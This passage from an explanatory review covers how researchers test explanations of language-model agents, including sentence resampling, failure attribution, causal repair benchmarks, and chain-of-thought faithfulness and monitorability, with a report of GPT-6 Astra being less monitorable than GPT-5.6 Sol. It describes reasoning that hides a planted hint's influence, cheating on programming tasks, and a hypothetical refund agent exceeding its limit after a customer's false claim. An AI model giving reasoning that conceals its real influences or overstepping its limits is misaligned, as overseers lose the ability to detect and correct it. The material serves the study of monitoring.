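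Researchers could fill this gap by adding explanations with deliberate errors to a prediction test that covers both ordinary and critical states. They could then calculate the correlation between fidelity and prediction accuracy separately for corridors and ledges. These correlations could easily differ, because a false reason usually still leads to the right prediction in a corridor, but someone who has learned the wrong reason will wrongly expect the robot to stop at a ledge without tape.

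## Do the same tests work for language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Researchers designed most of these tests for agents that choose from a short list of actions, such as left, straight and right. Many newer agents are language models, which produce text and can use it to operate other software. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning too, for example by rewarding them when they solve a mathematics problem or buy the right product in an online shop.

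Suppose a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning handles refunds for the warehouse's customers. It looks up an order, reads the refund policy and issues a refund. Each action is a piece of text, and some actions are tool calls, which make another program do something. The state is everything the agent has read and written so far, plus the orders and accounts its tool calls can change. One run can take dozens of actions, with many sentences of reasoning in between.

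The action-randomisation test fails for language-model agents because a random string of characters is hardly ever a valid tool call. The agent would get an error message and try again. If its mistake was to open last year's refund policy, replacing that action with a random string would only delay the mistake, so the step would look unimportant. The replacement has to be an action the agent might plausibly have taken, or should have taken.

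Measures that need Q-values are often unavailable too. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It gives every action in an attempt the same credit and doesn't train a network to estimate values. The model outputs a probability for each possible next word, but different wordings of the same plan split the probability between them, so high entropy may only mean that the plan can be phrased in many ways.

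### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model supply the replacement. They measure how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its final answer:

1. Let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it writes a new sentence and everything after it.
2. Let it continue 100 times from just after the original sentence.
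3. From the first group, discard the continuations whose new sentence means nearly the same as the original.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two groups.

The importance of the sentence is

D[ p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in SARFA. Without the third step, a decisive sentence could seem unimportant because the model simply writes it again in other words. True criticality has a milder form of this problem, since one in three of the warehouse robot's random actions is the one it would have taken anyway.

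The experiment used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. It covered one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with an average of 144 sentences per solution. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five base-16 digits by four binary digits each to get 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell until the thirteenth sentence, where it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply.

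An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, missed the thirteenth sentence because the new plan hadn't produced a result yet. Across all 20 solutions, this method made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more importance to sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. A calculation may be necessary for the answer but still follow almost automatically from the plan, much as the robot's position at the narrow door may follow from an earlier turn.

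Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. If either of two sentences is enough to lead to the answer, replacing one changes little, so both can look unimportant. The paper's measures of attention inside the network correlated only weakly with its resampling results (rank correlations of about 0.2).

Resampling also can't expose a mistake that the model always makes. If the refund agent opened last year's refund policy in all 100 continuations, there would be nothing to compare in the third step. Definitions of criticality that consider only the actions the agent might take have the same weakness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) extends resampling from sentences to an agent's actions and has the same limit. Its validation used synthetic examples with known causes.

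### Labels or repairs

People can recognise a mistake that the agent always makes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. They define the decisive error as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total looking for this step in the logs, and each was uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

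Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same steps. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5 percent of cases. The best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2 percent, compared with an average of about 11.6 percent for guessing.

The labels are predictions, because the experts judged what a correct action would have achieved without rerunning the agents. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, object that such benchmarks count a different but equally effective repair as wrong. They also cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always naming the last step would be correct 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing benchmarks.

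Canale and Soulis test a diagnosis by acting on it. A language model reads a failed run and proposes one new action at one step. The researchers restore the environment to the moment before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times with the new action and five times with the original one, and calculate

causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

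The second term serves as a placebo control because an agent may succeed on a second try without help. The score also keeps its sign, so unlike the fidelity score for game-playing agents, it distinguishes a repair from further damage.

The tasks take place in the simulated back office of an online shop, where an agent might have to calculate compensation for a late delivery and tell the current policy from an outdated one. The 62 failed runs averaged 66 steps. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points. However, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so little can be concluded from the ranking. When the researchers forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, which suggests that naming the last step is not a shortcut to a good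 score on these tasks.

A successful repair shows that the run could still have been saved at that step, but as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, the step may not have caused the failure. If the refund agent opened the wrong policy at step 10, opening the right one at step 40 might repair the run, but an investigator would still want to know about step 10.

These experiments also depend on restoring the earlier state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, checked this in 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of the language model. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time.

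Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing them could not have revealed the fault. The saved states lacked the position of the random-number generator, and all 24 matched once the researchers saved that too. The differences never changed the final grade, and nobody has measured whether they would affect a language model's behaviour. ReplayRCA avoids the problem because its environment has no randomness and its software checks that every earlier observation recurs exactly.

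### Credit for single actions

Repeated runs are expensive during training, when a developer would like to know which of an agent's thousands of actions to reinforce. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, estimate this without any extra runs. When an attempt is over, the model calculates how probable each of its actions was given what it had read at the time. It then repeats the calculation with the final outcome added to the text. The ratio is

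u = score with the outcome / score without it.

The method divides u by its average over the attempt to get the action's weight, limits that weight to a set range, and multiplies it by the discounted reward. Finally, it compares the weighted rewards of actions taken in the same state in different attempts.

The table shows success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. GiGPO and GraphGPO are other methods that assign credit to individual actions.

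| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% |
| GiGPO | 90.9% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO | 92.7% | 78.7% |
| RELACE | 96.4% | 79.4% |

The figures for the other methods come from earlier publications, and RELACE's lead over GraphGPO in WebShop is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Even so, RELACE beats GRPO by a large margin in both environments, which is evidence that assigning credit to single actions helps training.

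The result is much weaker evidence that the highly weighted actions decided the outcome. Chakrabarti and Indurthi themselves describe the weights as "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". For example, if knowing the outcome raised an action's score from 0.2 to 0.6, u would be 3. But an action that already scored 0.95 can't have a u above about 1.05, even if the whole task depended on it. And if a failed attempt earns no reward, the weights multiply zero, so they don't indicate where it went wrong. As with retraining from critical steps, the result shows that the method is useful to a developer with a particular training procedure.

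### Written reasoning as an explanation

A game-playing agent needs a separate program to explain it, but many language models write a possible explanation themselves in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before they answer or act. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so researchers can edit the explanation and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a saliency map. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. An edit that changes the answer shows that the text mattered, but the text may still be an incomplete or inaccurate account of what influenced the model.

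Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a known influence, as Greydanus and colleagues did with hint pixels. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added a cue to multiple-choice questions. When the cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, described that influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without this training. R1's reasoning was therefore much more faithful on this test, but it still left out the cue's influence in about four of every ten cases.

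The rate also depends on the kind of hint. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, summarised in *Lie to Me*, R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time, so a single percentage for a model's fidelity would hide this difference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints, and finds that reasoning models are more faithful, though not entirely.

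### Whether a reader can tell what the agent is doing

Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can tell what an agent is doing by reading its reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the benefit of the reasoning by comparing how accurate a monitor is when it reads the reasoning and when it sees only the prompt. This is the same design as a user study with and without an explanation, so it measures how useful the reasoning is for one task, detection.

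Suppose a customer falsely claims that a manager has approved a large refund, and the claim leads the refund agent to exceed its limit. If the agent's reasoning is "The customer is upset, so I will go over the limit", the stated reason is false, but a monitor can easily detect the violation. If the reasoning is only "The parcel was nine days late, so a refund is due", a monitor could miss the violation, even though the statement may be true and may have influenced the agent. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness. It measures monitorability by whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning includes every step needed for the answer.

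The distinction is less clear when the monitor must detect whether a planted hint influenced the answer, because the monitor can succeed only if the reasoning contains some trace of the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also points out a problem with these tests, which is that a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint.

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and in 40 of 100 without it (illustrative figures). The hint then accounts for only about 20 of the 60 answers, so a monitor that flags just those 20 shouldn't lose points for not flagging the other 40. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the share of answers that the monitor flags by the share attributable to the hint, and capping the score at 1. But a monitor that flags all 60 also gets a perfect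 score under this formula, so researchers still need to count false alarms.

### Results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details. In OpenAI's three kinds of test, a monitor had to determine whether a planted change had influenced the answer, which steps the model had taken to solve a problem, or whether the model's output had some measurable property, such as cheating on a programming task. The score, g-mean², combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches with the share of negative cases that it does not flag.

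Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw the reasoning, either alone or with the actions. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI did nothing in these tests to encourage the model to avoid detection.

According to OpenAI, most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which was more often empty and frequently lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer reasoning of similar length. It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. There, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the change. The same score falls both when reasoning is too short for the monitor to judge and when it is unfaithful in this way.

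Some differences had more to do with the monitor. In a test about asking for permission, OpenAI found that most of the missed cases it reviewed came from disagreements between the monitor and the program that assigned the correct answers. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models compared, and it may be better at interpreting reasoning like its own. Hase and colleagues' simulated reader had a bias of this kind, and a second monitor from another developer would help check whether Sol does too.

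Although Astra is less monitorable than Sol, OpenAI reports that it violates safety and security restrictions less often. But if it does violate one, a monitor that reads its reasoning is less likely to detect the violation. If monitorability keeps falling in future models, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### From detecting an error to preventing it

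*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cautions that a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't establish whether it will prevent harm. Canale and Soulis tested prevention directly by having five language models supervise 87 recorded runs, 62 of which had failed. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor saw the run so far without knowing how it would end. It could replace only one action per run. Each intervention reduced the supervisor's score by 5 points, and a needless one could also spoil a run that would have succeeded.

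GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest supervisor. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower as a supervisor than as a diagnoser. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, was one of the two best supervisors. An investigator who knows that a run failed has an easier task than an operator who must decide whether anything is wrong, so a diagnosis that satisfies the investigator is poor evidence that the same model can help the operator. But the supervisors were programs, and human operators might do better or worse.

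### Which lessons carry over

Random actions and rankings by Q-value don't transfer well to language-model agents, but researchers still have to change a step and run the agent again before they can claim that the step decided the outcome. They also have to specify the replacement, because resampling finds steps where the agent might have done something else, while a repair finds steps where a better action would have helped. Few researchers rerun agents this way yet. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored an intermediate state and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

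Regular testing is more important for a language model's written reasoning than for a saliency method. The model learns to produce its reasoning, so retraining can change the explanation as well as the behaviour. A saliency method stays the same when a developer retrains the agent, although its accuracy may change. The decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows that a good result for one model may not hold for the next.

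Averages are also still a problem, because OpenAI breaks down its monitorability results by task and by length of reasoning, but not by whether a step was decisive. Researchers could use resampling or repairs to find the decisive steps, then measure how well the monitor does at those steps alone.
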